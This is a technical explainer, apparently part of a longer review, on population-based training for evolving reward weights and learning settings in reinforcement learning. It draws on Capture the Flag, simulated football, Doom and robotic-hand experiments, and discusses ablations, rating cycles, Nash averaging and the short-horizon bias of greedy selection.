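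These results show how good the final agents were, but they provide almost no evidence about whether evolving the rewards was worthwhile, because every agent in the human tournaments had evolved rewards. The relevant evidence comes from agents that lacked one part of the method.

### What the comparison agents isolate

Jaderberg and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a system to see how much it contributed. They compared five versions of the training, each on both indoor and outdoor maps. In the simplest version, the agent played against copies of itself, was rewarded only for the match result, and learned nothing. In another, the agent also played itself but trained on the default points. It improved, then levelled off below the strong human players.

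The preprint gives the clearest numbers for a side test called two-player fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent collected as many flags as they could on indoor maps they had not seen before. Except for the last two rows, none of the agents had trained on this task. The numbers are averages over 10,000 matches:

| Agent | Reward in training | Flags per match |
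|---|---|---|
| Scripted bots | None | 14 |
| Self-play, simple network | Default points | 9 |
| PBT, simple network | Default points | 14 |
| PBT, simple network | Evolved weights | 23 |
| PBT, full FTW network | Evolved weights | 37 |
| Simple network, trained on fetch | 1 for each pickup or capture | 30 |
| Full FTW network, trained on fetch | 1 for each pickup or capture | 44 |

The step from 9 flags to 14 combines several changes. A population replaced the single agent that played itself, so agents had varied partners and could copy each other, and PBT could tune their learning settings. The step from 23 to 37 added the temporal hierarchy, the external memory, and four more settings for PBT to tune.

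The most important comparison here is between 14 and 23. Both agents had the same simple network, trained in a population with the same matchmaking, and used PBT to tune their learning settings, so only the reward differed. This is good evidence that the evolved rewards as a package beat the default points, but the package has several parts.

One possible reason the evolved rewards did better is that they covered more events. PBT with the default points could not penalise an opposing capture or reward a teammate's pickup, because the weights for those events were fixed at zero. A designer who added the seven missing events by hand, with any reasonable weights, might have got much of the benefit without evolving the weights.

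Another is the choice of starting values. The default points come from a scoring system made for human players, and nobody had tuned them for training a neural network. The population with evolved rewards started from up to 30 different random sets, and copying could spread the best of them. Even without mutation, this would be a small random search that might find something better than the defaults.

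The third possible source of the gain is change during the run, which sets PBT apart from other searches. The large early reward for pickups and its later decline fit this explanation, but the fetch result would be the same if the gain had come from the starting values.

There may be smaller effects too. Differences in the overall size of the rewards can act like differences in the entropy cost. Agents with different rewards probably also play differently, which would give the population more varied partners to learn from.

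The fetch test offers a hint about the missing events. With no opponents on the map, nobody can steal a flag, return one or tag an agent. Only four of the thirteen events can occur: a pickup or a capture by either player. The default points reward three of these, so the evolved rewards improved performance at something the default points already rewarded. This is evidence against the idea that the whole gain came from teaching agents to defend. The wider range of rewards might still have helped indirectly, by letting the network learn about maps and flags more quickly.

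PBT also did not select agents for their performance on fetch. An agent that spends half its time guarding an empty base will score badly on fetch but might still win real matches. The two agents that trained on fetch, with a reward of 1 for each pickup or capture, each collected seven more flags than their counterparts with evolved rewards. That's no surprise, but it shows that a very simple fixed reward can work well when it fits the task.

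The preprint includes no control that separates these explanations. Jaderberg and colleagues did not train new agents from scratch on the final evolved weights, keep a random starting set fixed throughout a run, or compare PBT with an outer-loop search. The 2019 summary mentions only the two self-play baselines. The experiment therefore does not show that weights that change during training are better than a well-chosen fixed set, or that PBT found better weights than another method would have found with the same compute.

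There is also no version with the full FTW network and the default points, so the effect of evolved rewards on the final agent is unknown. The simple network went from 14 flags to 23, but the full network might have gained more from the richer reward, or less if its better memory had made up for a poor reward. Although 10,000 matches measure a given set of agents precisely, the fetch results don't show how much a second population would differ.

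Later work confirms how much the network matters. *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues, 2020) reused the Capture the Flag training, including its evolved reward weights, and changed only the recurrent part of the network. Agents with a simple recurrent network won about 50 per cent of their matches against bots of the second-highest level, while agents with the best new design won nearly 90 per cent after 1.5 billion steps. The same method of evolving rewards can therefore produce a mediocre player or a very good one, depending on the network, so the victory over human players is not a measure of what reward evolution adds.

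### The limitations that DeepMind named

Jaderberg and colleagues list three limitations in the preprint's closing discussion. PBT's search over rewards and settings is greedy, keeping the population diverse is difficult, and the reinforcement learning updates vary a lot because it is hard to tell which actions earned a later reward.

Population-based training is greedy because it compares agents by their current ratings. A new set of reward weights might make an agent slightly worse for 20,000 games, while it learns to coordinate with its teammate, and much better after that. But the agent becomes eligible for comparison again after 1,000 games, so a higher-rated agent may well overwrite it before it improves. This greediness could explain why the weight on pickups fell. Lowering it may have helped agents win at that moment, but nobody knows whether agents that kept it high for longer would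 have ended up stronger.

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) later made the same criticism of PBT in general and proposed a version that selects part of the population for long-term performance.

The lack of diversity does more harm here than in a single-agent task because the 30 agents are also one another's teammates and opponents. When one lineage takes over, the agents can no longer practise against a different style of play.

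## Further runs: simulated football, Doom and robotic hands

DeepMind's later football project used the same method with four reward terms instead of thirteen, which makes it easier to relate the changing weights to how the agents played. A second football project gave the players human-like bodies. Researchers at Intel and the University of Southern California tried a similar search on the video game Doom.

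### Two-a-side football with four reward terms

Each player in Liu and colleagues' first football game is a sphere with a box for a head and two fixed arms. It can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks the ball by spinning so that an arm hits it. Players choose a new action 20 times a second. They can't collide with one another, so there are no fouls. A match ends at the first goal, or after 45 seconds without one.

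The internal reward had terms for scoring, the player's speed towards the ball, and the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal, plus a penalty for conceding. PBT adjusted the weight of each, along with learning settings such as the learning rate.

The population had 32 agents, and a program drew four at random for each match. An agent could first copy another after learning from 2 billion frames (steps of play), and again every 400 million frames. At each opportunity, it was compared with a randomly chosen agent and copied that agent if it trailed by more than about 21 rating points, which is equivalent to the 47 per cent rule. It copied the network and about half of the settings, and then each setting had a 10 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent.

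A run of 50 billion frames allows about 120 comparisons. Even if an agent had copied another at every comparison, each of its reward weights would have mutated only about 12 times, and 12 increases in a row would raise a weight only ninefold. Any large change in the population's weights must therefore have come mostly from selection among the starting values.

### From chasing the ball to passing it

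The weight on running towards the ball soon fell relative to the other reward weights. The players quickly learned to run at the ball as fast as they could, then did so less and less. Teammates crowded together at first but later spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became much more common.

Liu and colleagues also directly tested passing, which none of the reward terms rewarded. They gave one player the ball, put two opponents in front of it, and placed a teammate on the left or the right. After 5 billion steps of training, the player tried to dribble past the opponents wherever its teammate was. Over 100 trials, the team completed no passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other, while the opponents made 100 and 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, passes rose to 76 and 56, and interceptions fell to 24 and 27.

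The penalty for conceding a goal fell towards zero early in the run and rose again towards the end. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agents first learning to score and then adding defence.

The final measure counted a draw as half a win. Because a match ends at the first goal, equal weights on scoring and conceding would reward wins, draws and defeats in the same proportions as that measure, apart from discounting and the two ball terms. When the conceding penalty is close to zero, a draw earns about the same as a defeat, so the agent has less reason to play for a draw. It still has some reason to defend, because it can no longer score once the opponents do. The population therefore trained for part of the run on a reward that differed from the final measure, though the reward later moved closer to it.

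A low penalty may suit beginners, who can do little to prevent a goal and would be penalized almost at random. But the agents copied one another and their weights mutated only a few times, so chance could also explain part of this pattern. The 2019 paper repeats one simpler run with three random seeds, but its discussion of that test covers learning settings, not reward weights.

In some versions, each reward term also had its own discount factor. The discount factors for scoring, conceding and moving the ball towards the goal rose during training, so the agents gave more weight to these rewards when they were distant. The discount factor for running towards the ball fell once the agents had learned to move.

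### What each part added

Liu and colleagues compared different versions of the training by testing the agents against three fixed teams that had not taken part in it. They measured the average goal difference, which equals the share of matches won minus the share lost, because no match has more than one goal. A score of 0.2 could mean 60 per cent wins and 40 per cent defeats.

| Addition | Effect |
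|---|---|
| Copying and mutation, with rewards only for goals | Results improved soon after copying began at 2 billion steps |
| The two ball terms, with evolving weights | Agents beat a random opponent almost from the start |
| Memory in the network | Agents drew level with the fixed teams after 22 billion steps instead of 35 billion |
| A separate discount factor and value estimate for each term | Agents reached a score of 0.2 after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, but finished lower |

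The comparison does not include a version with fixed weights on the ball terms. Liu and colleagues added these terms and began evolving their weights at the same time, so the experiment shows that the two changes together help, but not that players given a small fixed reward for approaching the ball would have kept chasing it. The best evidence that evolving the weights mattered is that the weight on chasing fell as the players started to pass. This is only suggestive, because the players could have improved before the weight fell.

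The version with separate discount factors, shown in the last row of the table, did worse in the end against the three fixed teams but had the highest Elo rating in a tournament of 50,000 matches among the best teams from five populations. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the training populations were less diverse than the fixed teams. The agent with the highest rating among similar players may therefore not be the best choice against unfamiliar ones.

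### Three teams that no rating can rank

The fixed teams came from a group of ten that Liu and colleagues had trained earlier in various ways. After a million matches among the ten, they found a cycle in which team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A.

An Elo rating puts every team on a single scale, so it can't represent a cycle. B had the highest rating at 1,084, C was second at 1,069 and A was fifth at 1,016. From these ratings, the standard formula predicts that B will win about 60 per cent of its matches against A (the paper gives 62 per cent), but B won only 40.3 per cent.

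This matters for PBT because the same kind of rating decided which agents survived. Suppose A, B and C were agents in a population that used the 47 per cent rule. A's predicted win rate would be 40 per cent against B and 42 per cent against C, so A would copy whichever of them it was compared with. The population could lose A's style of play even though it was the best answer to B, the highest-rated agent. The remaining agents could then no longer practise against that style.

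The three teams came from separate training schemes, and ratings in the football population came from matches with changing teammates. The example therefore shows what could happen under the rule. Liu and colleagues did not observe it during a run. But finding a cycle among only ten teams suggests that the problem is not rare in this game.

A method called Nash averaging avoids it. Instead of asking how a team does against everyone, it finds a mixture of teams that no single team can beat on average, and scores each team against that mixture. Suppose A beats B by an average of 0.1 goals, B beats C by 0.3, and C beats A by 0.2. The mixture is then one half A, one third B and one sixth C. Against it, A's average goal difference is:

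$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-0.2) = 0$$

B and C also score zero, so all three are equally good and none is an obvious candidate for replacement. Adding ten copies of C doesn't change these scores, because the copies split C's weight in the mixture. Under Elo, the extra copies would raise B's rating and lower A's.

In 2019, Liu and colleagues used this method only to choose and weight the fixed teams. Selection during training still relied on Elo ratings.

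### Football with human-like bodies

DeepMind's next football project used Nash averaging as its final measure. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) replaced the spheres with bodies that have 56 controllable joints. A player now had to learn to stand, run and get up after a fall before it could learn to play football.

Training had three stages. In the first, networks learned to imitate about 1 hour and 45 minutes of recorded human movement, without PBT. In the second, separate populations learned four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant point. In the third, a population of 16 agents played two-a-side matches. PBT adjusted reward weights in both the drills and the matches.

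The match reward again had four terms, each with its own weight and discount factor. Players also incurred a penalty when their movements didn't resemble any of the four drills. PBT tuned the weights, the discount factors, the size of this penalty and the importance of each drill. These made 13 settings in total, in addition to learning settings such as the learning rate.

Liu and colleagues also changed one of the reward terms. In 2019, every player earned a reward for running towards the ball. Now only the player closest to the ball on each team earned it, so the reward no longer encouraged both teammates to chase the ball. This change corrected by hand part of the problem that the earlier search had dealt with by lowering a weight.

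The matches also tested each agent more directly than those in earlier projects, which had mixed different agents in a team and estimated what each contributed. Here, two copies of one agent played two copies of another, so an agent that got in its own copy's way lost matches and received a low score.

The agent with the lowest score copied the network of a randomly chosen member of the population and mixed that member's settings with its own before mutating them. The best agent was therefore no more likely to be copied than an average one. This should preserve variety for longer than copying only the top agents, although good settings will also spread more slowly.

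Each match population trained for 80 billion steps, which took six weeks. The system used 4,096 processors to simulate matches, 128 servers to choose the players' actions, and a machine with one core per player to train the networks. Ten successive rounds of an outer-loop search would have taken more than a year.

The players again began by chasing the ball, and during the first day teammates increasingly crowded around it. By the end, when a team had a player within two metres of the ball, that player's teammate stayed further away more than 85 per cent of the time. About 6 per cent of touches were passes of at least five metres, and 40 per cent of those passes travelled more than ten metres. In the 2019 game, a falling reward for chasing could explain this kind of change. Here the change happened even though the reward already favoured only one chaser, so competition between improving teams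 may have been enough to teach players to divide the work.

### When more reward terms made players worse

Liu and colleagues trained three populations under each of four schemes and tested the best players against 13 fixed opponents:

| Scheme | Result |
|---|---|
| Four reward terms and drills | Best results, similar in all three populations |
| Two extra terms for teamwork | Good players, but generally worse than the standard ones |
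| Four reward terms without drills | Poor. Two populations rolled across the pitch, and the third learned to run but fell on the ball and hit it with its hands |
| Rewards only for goals, with drills | Very poor. Players scored goals but couldn't get up after a fall |

The most useful result for a reward search is that the two extra terms did harm, although both sound sensible. With them, the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30 per cent more slowly than with the standard reward. One term rewarded a player for kicking the ball towards its teammate, and the other rewarded the team for spreading out to control more of the pitch.

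The two extra terms brought two more weights and two more discount factors, which increased the number of settings from 13 to 17. The search over six terms did worse than the search over four. An ideal search couldn't have done worse, because setting both extra weights to zero gives the standard reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that PBT struggled with the larger number of settings, perhaps because it had only 16 agents.

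Even if PBT had selected against the harmful reward term, removing it might have been slow, because small mutations take many steps to bring a weight close to zero. Meanwhile, the agents would keep learning from a reward that encourages the wrong behavior. A designer with a small population should therefore have a good reason for each reward term and shouldn't count on PBT to remove the bad ones.

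The populations without drills show a different limitation. PBT could reweight their standard reward terms, yet none learned to play upright football with its feet. Rolling towards the ball earns reward for speed, as running does, and is easier to learn. No combination of the four weights directly distinguishes between the two. The drills solved this by giving the players examples of useful movement.

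All four schemes used PBT and none kept the reward weights fixed, so comparing them doesn't show how much PBT or the evolving weights contributed. The three populations with the standard reward reached similar levels, so the result is unlikely to have come from a single lucky run. However, that consistency could have come as much from the drills as from the evolving weights.

### Doom on one computer

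The football projects needed large computing clusters. *Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) showed that reward weights could also be evolved on a much smaller setup. Sample Factory is software for fast reinforcement learning on one machine, and the team used it to train agents to play Doom, a first-person shooting game. Eight agents trained together on a computer with 36 processor cores and four graphics processors. Each agent played for 2.5 billion frames, for a total of about 18 years of game time across all eight.

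The agents learned from the image on the screen and a few numbers, such as their health and ammunition. They received rewards for killing an opponent or picking up a new weapon, and penalties for dying or losing armour. PBT tuned the weights of these rewards, the learning rate and the setting that controls how random the agents' actions are.

In one experiment, the agents fought each other in one-on-one duels. The final measure was 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, so a draw counted the same as a defeat, unlike in football.

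PBT worked differently here than in the football projects. Every 5 million frames, Petrenko and colleagues changed the settings of the bottom 70 per cent of the population. An agent also copied the best agent's network and settings, but only if its win rate was less than half the best agent's. If the best agent won 70 per cent of its matches, an agent that won 36 per cent would keep its network and continue training with changed settings.

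Each run had 500 such rounds, so mutation could change the reward weights many more times than in football. An agent that often ranked low could try hundreds of changes without losing what it had learned. But the population was also worse at removing bad changes. If a mutation made an agent slightly worse, the agent kept the new settings until another mutation changed them or it fell far enough behind to copy the leader. Its reward weights could therefore drift for a long time.

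Noise in the measured win rates affected the two decisions differently. Doom normally runs at 35 frames a second, so an agent that played 5 million frames itself would complete about 600 four-minute matches, and its measured win rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. An error of that size is too small to make a good agent look half as strong as the leader, but it could easily determine whether an agent in the middle of the ranking got new settings.

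Petrenko and colleagues then played 100 matches between the best agent from this population and the best from another population, which had trained against scripted opponents. The agent trained in duels won 78, lost 3 and drew 19. The researchers write that this demonstrates population-based training produced more robust agents. However, both populations used PBT and differed mainly in whether their opponents changed or followed scripts, so the result is better evidence for the benefit of varied opponents than of evolving rewards. It also compares only one agent from each population.

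Neither population reached the level of expert human players. Petrenko and colleagues point out that people can locate an opponent by the sound of them firing or picking up ammunition, which the agents couldn't do.

### Tasks without rivals

The Capture the Flag and football results leave some doubt about how widely the method applies, because copying a strong agent in these games also gives the rest of the population a stronger opponent. PBT can therefore help even if it doesn't improve the reward weights. Tasks in which agents train alone don't have this effect.

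The humanoid football drills are one example. Each agent practised alone, and Liu and colleagues compared agents by how well they did the drill. In the dribbling drill, for instance, the final measure was the total over an episode of:

$$e^{-d/2}$$

Here d is the distance between the ball and a moving target. The measure is 1 on each step when the ball is on the target and about 0.37 when it is two metres away. To help players early in training, the internal reward also included the player's speed towards the ball and the ball's speed towards the target. PBT could change the weights of these terms without changing what counted as good dribbling.

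Unlike a rating, a score of this kind doesn't depend on which other agents are in the population, and it can't produce a cycle like the one among the football teams.

The designer still has to keep the measure separate from the reward terms that help agents early in training. For the shooting drill, the main text describes the measure as whether the ball reaches the goal, but an appendix table also includes the ball's speed towards the goal. If the table is right, a hard shot that narrowly misses could score better than a slow ball that goes in, depending on how the two parts are scaled.

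Three separate searches gave about equal results for following and shooting. Dribbling and kicking to a target were slower to learn, and their results varied somewhat between searches. PBT can therefore find workable rewards for an agent that trains alone, but these searches don't test whether it beats a fixed set of weights, because every search used PBT.

Petrenko and colleagues also trained eight Doom agents against scripted bots instead of learning opponents, in duels and in a free-for-all called Deathmatch. The agents soon won every match, even at the highest difficulty. Win rate could then no longer be used to distinguish between good agents and slightly better ones, so Petrenko and colleagues used the number of kills instead. The agents' final average scores were 34.7 against 3.6 in duels and 80.5 against 12.6 in Deathmatch.

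The same issue arises with the simulated robot hands in DexPBT, which learned to handle objects. Once every hand meets the current tolerance, the designer learns little from comparing them. In football, the other agents make the test stricter as they improve, but the hands have no opponents, so the designer has to make it stricter.

Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues reported that their population-based method clearly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on these tasks. This is evidence that PBT is useful outside competitive games. But better reward weights are only one possible reason for the gain. In work on other simulated robots, Doulazmi and colleagues found that a population can greatly improve results even when no settings change, because unlucky agents continue from the networks of luckier ones.

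PBT can tune a learning rate without changing the reward, so a project that uses PBT has not necessarily evolved its rewards. Doulazmi and colleagues cite Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), who trained simulated drivers through self-play, as a recent example of PBT in reinforcement learning, but that citation alone does not show that the driving project evolved its rewards.

The table compares the competitive projects and the Doom runs against bots. "Controls" lists the comparisons that help to show what the method contributed:

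| Project | Agents | Reward settings that evolved | Final measure | Selection interval | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | 30 | Weights of 13 game events | Match results, as Elo ratings | At least 1,000 games between changes | PBT with the game's default points |
| Football with simple bodies | 32 | Weights of 4 terms, and in some versions their discount factors | Match results, as Elo ratings | 400 million frames, after an initial 2 billion | Training without copying or mutation, and PBT with rewards only for goals |
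| Football with human-like bodies | 16 | Weights and discount factors of 4 terms, and 5 settings for imitating drills | Match results, by Nash averaging | A set amount of play | More reward terms, fewer terms, or no drills, all with PBT |
| Doom | 8 | Weights of events such as kills, deaths and weapon pickups | Wins in self-play, kills against bots | 5 million frames | Self-play compared with training against bots, both with PBT |

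## When selection looks only a short way ahead

In these projects, new reward weights had little time to affect an agent's performance before the next comparison. The gap between comparisons could be as short as 0.2 per cent of the run in Capture the Flag and Doom, and it was 0.8 per cent in football with simple bodies. PBT therefore selects reward weights by their short-term results, although the designer wants the best agent at the end of training. Jaderberg and colleagues called the method "inherently greedy" when they introduced it in 2017.

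Suppose a member with network θ trains on reward weights w for one selection interval, and write U_w(θ) for the network that results. If m intervals remain, including this one, PBT measures the first of these quantities and the designer wants to know the second:

$$\text{measured: } F\big(U_w(\theta)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{wanted: } \max_{w_2,\dots,w_m} F\Big(U_{w_m}\big(\cdots U_{w_2}(U_w(\theta))\big)\Big)$$

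The second quantity is the best final result that any later sequence of reward weights could produce, starting from the network trained with w. Nobody can measure it without training to the end. Greedy selection uses the first quantity instead, which does no harm as long as both quantities rank the candidates the same way.

### Two sets of weights that change places

In this invented example, two football players start from the same network, which wins 40 per cent of its matches against a fixed set of opponents. One trains on weights A and the other on weights B:

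| Intervals of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate with weights A | 40% | 48% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Win rate with weights B | 40% | 42% | 47% | 55% | 60% |

If PBT compares the players after one interval, A leads by 48 per cent to 42. The player with weights B then copies the other's network and weights, and the search ends at 51 per cent. If PBT first compares them after three intervals, B leads by 55 per cent to 51, survives, and reaches 60 per cent. Doubling the interval would not be enough, because A still leads after two.

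Playing more matches to measure the win rates more precisely would make PBT choose wrongly more often. With 1,000 matches per player, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so B would come out ahead after one interval less than 1 per cent of the time.

The player with weights B can survive a low score for a while if other members do worse. Truncation selection replaces only the bottom fifth or quarter of the population, so a player scoring 42 per cent is safe while enough others score 35. But as copies of the player with weights A spread, the weakest members are replaced, and 42 per cent becomes the lowest score.

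### Reward terms that pay off late

The mechanism suggests that exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting new places or trying unfamiliar actions, are among the reward terms most at risk. An agent that explores spends less time on what it already does well, so cutting the bonus can raise its win rate immediately. The harm from never finding a better strategy appears much later or not at all.

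Selection that looks only a short way ahead can also remove rewards for skills that depend on other skills. A football player gains little from passing until it can aim and a teammate can receive the ball. A humanoid player may lose matches while it practises getting up after a fall. When teams mix members of the population, a new weight may help only once several members have it, so the first member to have it would get no benefit.

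Short trials can also select against penalties for rare disasters. If a mistake loses a match once in 5,000 games, a trial of 1,000 games will usually not include it, and the agent without the penalty may look slightly better because it plays more boldly.

### When selection can correct itself

PBT can later reverse a greedy choice. Suppose every player has settled on weights A at 51 per cent, and further training on A brings no improvement. If a mutation then produces weights B and the player reaches 52 per cent in the next interval, PBT will select B. The early mistake wasted some training time but did not rule out the better strategy. In Liu and colleagues' football experiments, the penalty for conceding fell and later rose again, which is consistent with this pattern.

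This correction works only if B does better within one interval, starting from the current population. If the player first drops to 49 per cent while it adjusts, PBT will remove B again, however good the later results would have been.

The alternative may also have died out. If B has ten times A's weight on passing, small mutations can restore that weight only through a series of intermediate values, each of which has to survive selection. PBT can avoid this by occasionally resampling the weight.

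Finally, the policy may have lost the ability to learn the skill. Suppose a pass takes three particular actions in a row. A policy that picks each one 10 per cent of the time completes the pass once in 1,000 attempts. After long training on other rewards, those probabilities may have fallen to 1 per cent each, and the policy then completes the pass once in a million attempts. Raising the weight on passing at that point has almost no effect, because the policy hardly ever completes a pass and earns the reward.

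### Learning rates that fell too early

The clearest measurement of the damage comes from image classification. In their 2021 paper on FIRE PBT, a less greedy version of PBT, Dalibard and Jaderberg trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training images. They tuned only the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the network's parameters.

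Good schedules for this task keep the learning rate high for a long time. The standard hand-tuned one holds it constant until the thirtieth pass through the images, cuts it to a tenth, and cuts it again after 60 and 80 passes. Each cut brings an immediate jump in accuracy. PBT lowered the rate from the start. It compared members every 2,400 steps, or about every two passes, so a member that kept a high rate until the thirtieth pass would have had to survive about 15 comparisons against members that had already gained accuracy by lowering theirs.

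To test the schedules themselves, Dalibard and Jaderberg trained new networks from scratch on each one:

| Source of the schedule | Members | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PBT | 50 | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 22 | 76.0% |
| FIRE PBT | 50 | 76.5% |
| Hand-tuned, with the overall scale chosen by random search | 50 | 76.6% |

Each method ran five times, and the standard deviations were at most 0.7 points. The new networks inherited only the schedules from the search, so the gap of nearly five points comes from the schedules. PBT with 50 members also did much worse than FIRE PBT with 22, so a lack of computing power does not explain the gap.

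### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, explained mathematically why searches that look a few steps ahead choose learning rates that are too small. They studied methods that adjust training settings by following a gradient, without any population. They call the error short-horizon bias, and they demonstrate it on a simple loss, which training tries to minimise:

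$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\left(\theta_i^2 + \sigma_i^2\right)$$

The curvature h_i determines how steeply the loss rises in direction i. Each training step follows the slope of a noisy version of this loss, whose minimum is shifted along direction i by a random amount with variance σ_i². All directions share one learning rate.

In a test with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, Wu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the learning rate and the momentum, a setting that carries part of each step over into the next. Choosing both at every step to minimise the loss after that step gave a final loss of 63.86. The best fixed values gave 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 gave 4.25. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then reduced it.

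An invented version with two directions is small enough to work out. The steep direction has curvature 1 and noise variance 1, and the shallow direction has curvature 0.01 and no noise. Leaving out the part of the loss that no training can remove, the steep direction starts with a loss of 0.5 and the shallow one with 2. Without momentum, a step with learning rate α changes the average squared error in each direction as follows:

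$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_i^2] \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha h_i)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_i^2] + (\alpha h_i \sigma_i)^2$$

With a learning rate of 1, the shallow loss shrinks by 2 per cent per step, but noise keeps the steep loss at 0.5. With a rate of 0.1, the steep loss falls to 0.08 in ten steps and eventually to 0.03, but the shallow loss shrinks by only 0.2 per cent per step.

Now let two members try the two rates, and let the one with the higher loss copy the other's network at each comparison before both rates get another trial:

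| Comparison | Steps the winning lineage spends at the high rate | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | 0 | 1.66 |
| Every 20 steps | First 20 | 1.17 |
| Every 50 steps | First 50 | 0.69 |
| None: the designer lowers the rate after 90 steps | First 90 | 0.41 |

After ten steps, the low rate leads with a loss of 2.04 against 2.14. Greedy selection then never returns to the high rate, even though that rate remains available at every comparison. Switching back would raise the loss by about 0.47 in the steep direction, while faster progress in the shallow direction would lower it by at most 0.32 before the next comparison. Longer intervals between comparisons help, but even an interval of half the run gives a worse result than the simple plan in the last row.

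Wu and colleagues proved that choosing the learning rate greedily is optimal for plain gradient descent on such a loss if curvature and noise are the same in every direction. Earlier work had shown the same for losses without noise. Most neural networks have both noise and very unequal curvature. After 20,000 steps of training a network to classify handwritten digits, the training loss was more than a thousand times as large with a schedule tuned for the loss after 100 steps as with one tuned for all 20,000. The difference in classification error was smaller.

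For these experiments, Wu and colleagues gave the tuning method far more computation than anyone would in practice, so that they could attribute the results to the short horizon and not to a poor search. They also warn that a better search for short-term gains could make the final result worse.

*To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compared five versions of PBT on image classification and reinforcement learning. Versions that choose settings with a statistical model, as PB2 does, tended to be greedier than those that change them at random. Greediness helped on tasks where quick gains also improved the final result and hurt on the others, so no version was best in both cases. The paper also corrects the theory behind the model-based versions. The proofs show only that their results approach those of the greedy schedule, although earlier papers had claimed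 that they approach those of the best possible one.

### Control tasks where PBT fell behind random search

Doulazmi and colleagues showed how greed affects reinforcement learning over long runs. With their simulated robots, they tuned the learning rate and the entropy cost. PBT compared 32 agents every million steps, and random search trained the same number with fixed settings. A third method, multiple-frequencies PBT (MF-PBT), is their remedy. The scores are averages over the middle half of seven repetitions:

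| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps | MF-PBT, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

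After 50 million steps, PBT was clearly behind random search only on Humanoid, but after a billion it was behind on every task except Hopper. The change was most striking on Walker2D, where PBT led by 15 per cent at 50 million steps and then hardly improved over the remaining 950 million, while random search more than doubled its score. A designer who stopped both searches at 50 million steps would have wrongly concluded that PBT was the better method for Walker2D.

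In one Humanoid run, PBT reduced the learning rate so far that the agent stopped improving after 340 million steps. Humanoid agents can also settle into odd habits such as running on one leg. To learn a better gait, they first have to fall over a lot, and if an agent does this between two comparisons, PBT will probably replace its network.

PB2 progressed much like PBT and also ended behind random search. Larger populations did not reliably fix the problem either. Going from 32 to 80 agents greatly improved PBT on Hopper but did not solve the problem on Walker2D, and on Humanoid PBT did worse with 64 agents than with 32.

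Short-sighted choices of settings are only one reason PBT falls behind. It could also fall behind when nobody tuned any settings, because repeated copying makes the agents alike. In addition, Doulazmi and colleagues took their interval of a million steps from earlier work with shorter runs, and it is only a thousandth of the length of these runs. The table is therefore stronger evidence against using a customary interval in a longer run than against PBT itself.

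### Longer selection intervals

The simplest remedy is to compare agents less often, so that slow improvements have time to appear. Doulazmi and colleagues repeated the experiment with intervals of 10, 25 and 50 million steps, and most of these searches beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah.

Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, found similar differences in runs of 150 million steps with eight agents. PBT and its variants did best on Humanoid when the interval between rounds of copying was 10 or 33 per cent of the run, and on Hopper when it was 1 or 3 per cent. An interval of a third of the run leaves time for only two rounds of copying before the run ends.

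With a longer interval, bad agents use computation for longer and settings can change less often. In a run of a billion steps, an interval of 50 million steps allows 20 comparisons, instead of the 1,000 allowed by an interval of 1 million. If each reward weight has a 5 per cent chance of mutating after a copy, as in Capture the Flag, it will change at most about once along a lineage over those 20 comparisons. Longer intervals therefore also need larger and more frequent mutations.

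The right interval length is also hard to know in advance. Trying four lengths means running the whole population four times, which removes much of the advantage of population-based training over an outer-loop search.

### FIRE PBT: judging a network by how fast it improves

FIRE PBT (Faster Improvement Rate PBT) tries to predict long-term results without waiting for them. Dalibard and Jaderberg divide the population into groups. The first group runs ordinary, greedy PBT. A parent group behind it is meant to produce networks that will do well once they train with the first group's settings, and there can be more parent groups behind that one.

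Extra workers called evaluators test the parent group. An evaluator copies a network from the parent group and the settings of the greedy group's best member, then trains the network with those settings and records its score. A network that has trained at a high learning rate may score badly at first, but it improves quickly when the evaluator trains it at the greedy group's low rate.

The method compares two such score curves only from the point where they reach the same level. Suppose one evaluator starts at a win rate of 50 per cent and reaches 56 after three intervals. Another starts at 44, reaches 50 after one interval, and reaches 59 three intervals later. The second counts as better despite its lower start, because it gained nine points in the three intervals after reaching 50 per cent, while the first gained six. If an evaluator improves significantly faster than its target in the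 greedy group, the target replaces its own network with the evaluator's. The final network has then trained under the settings of each group in turn.

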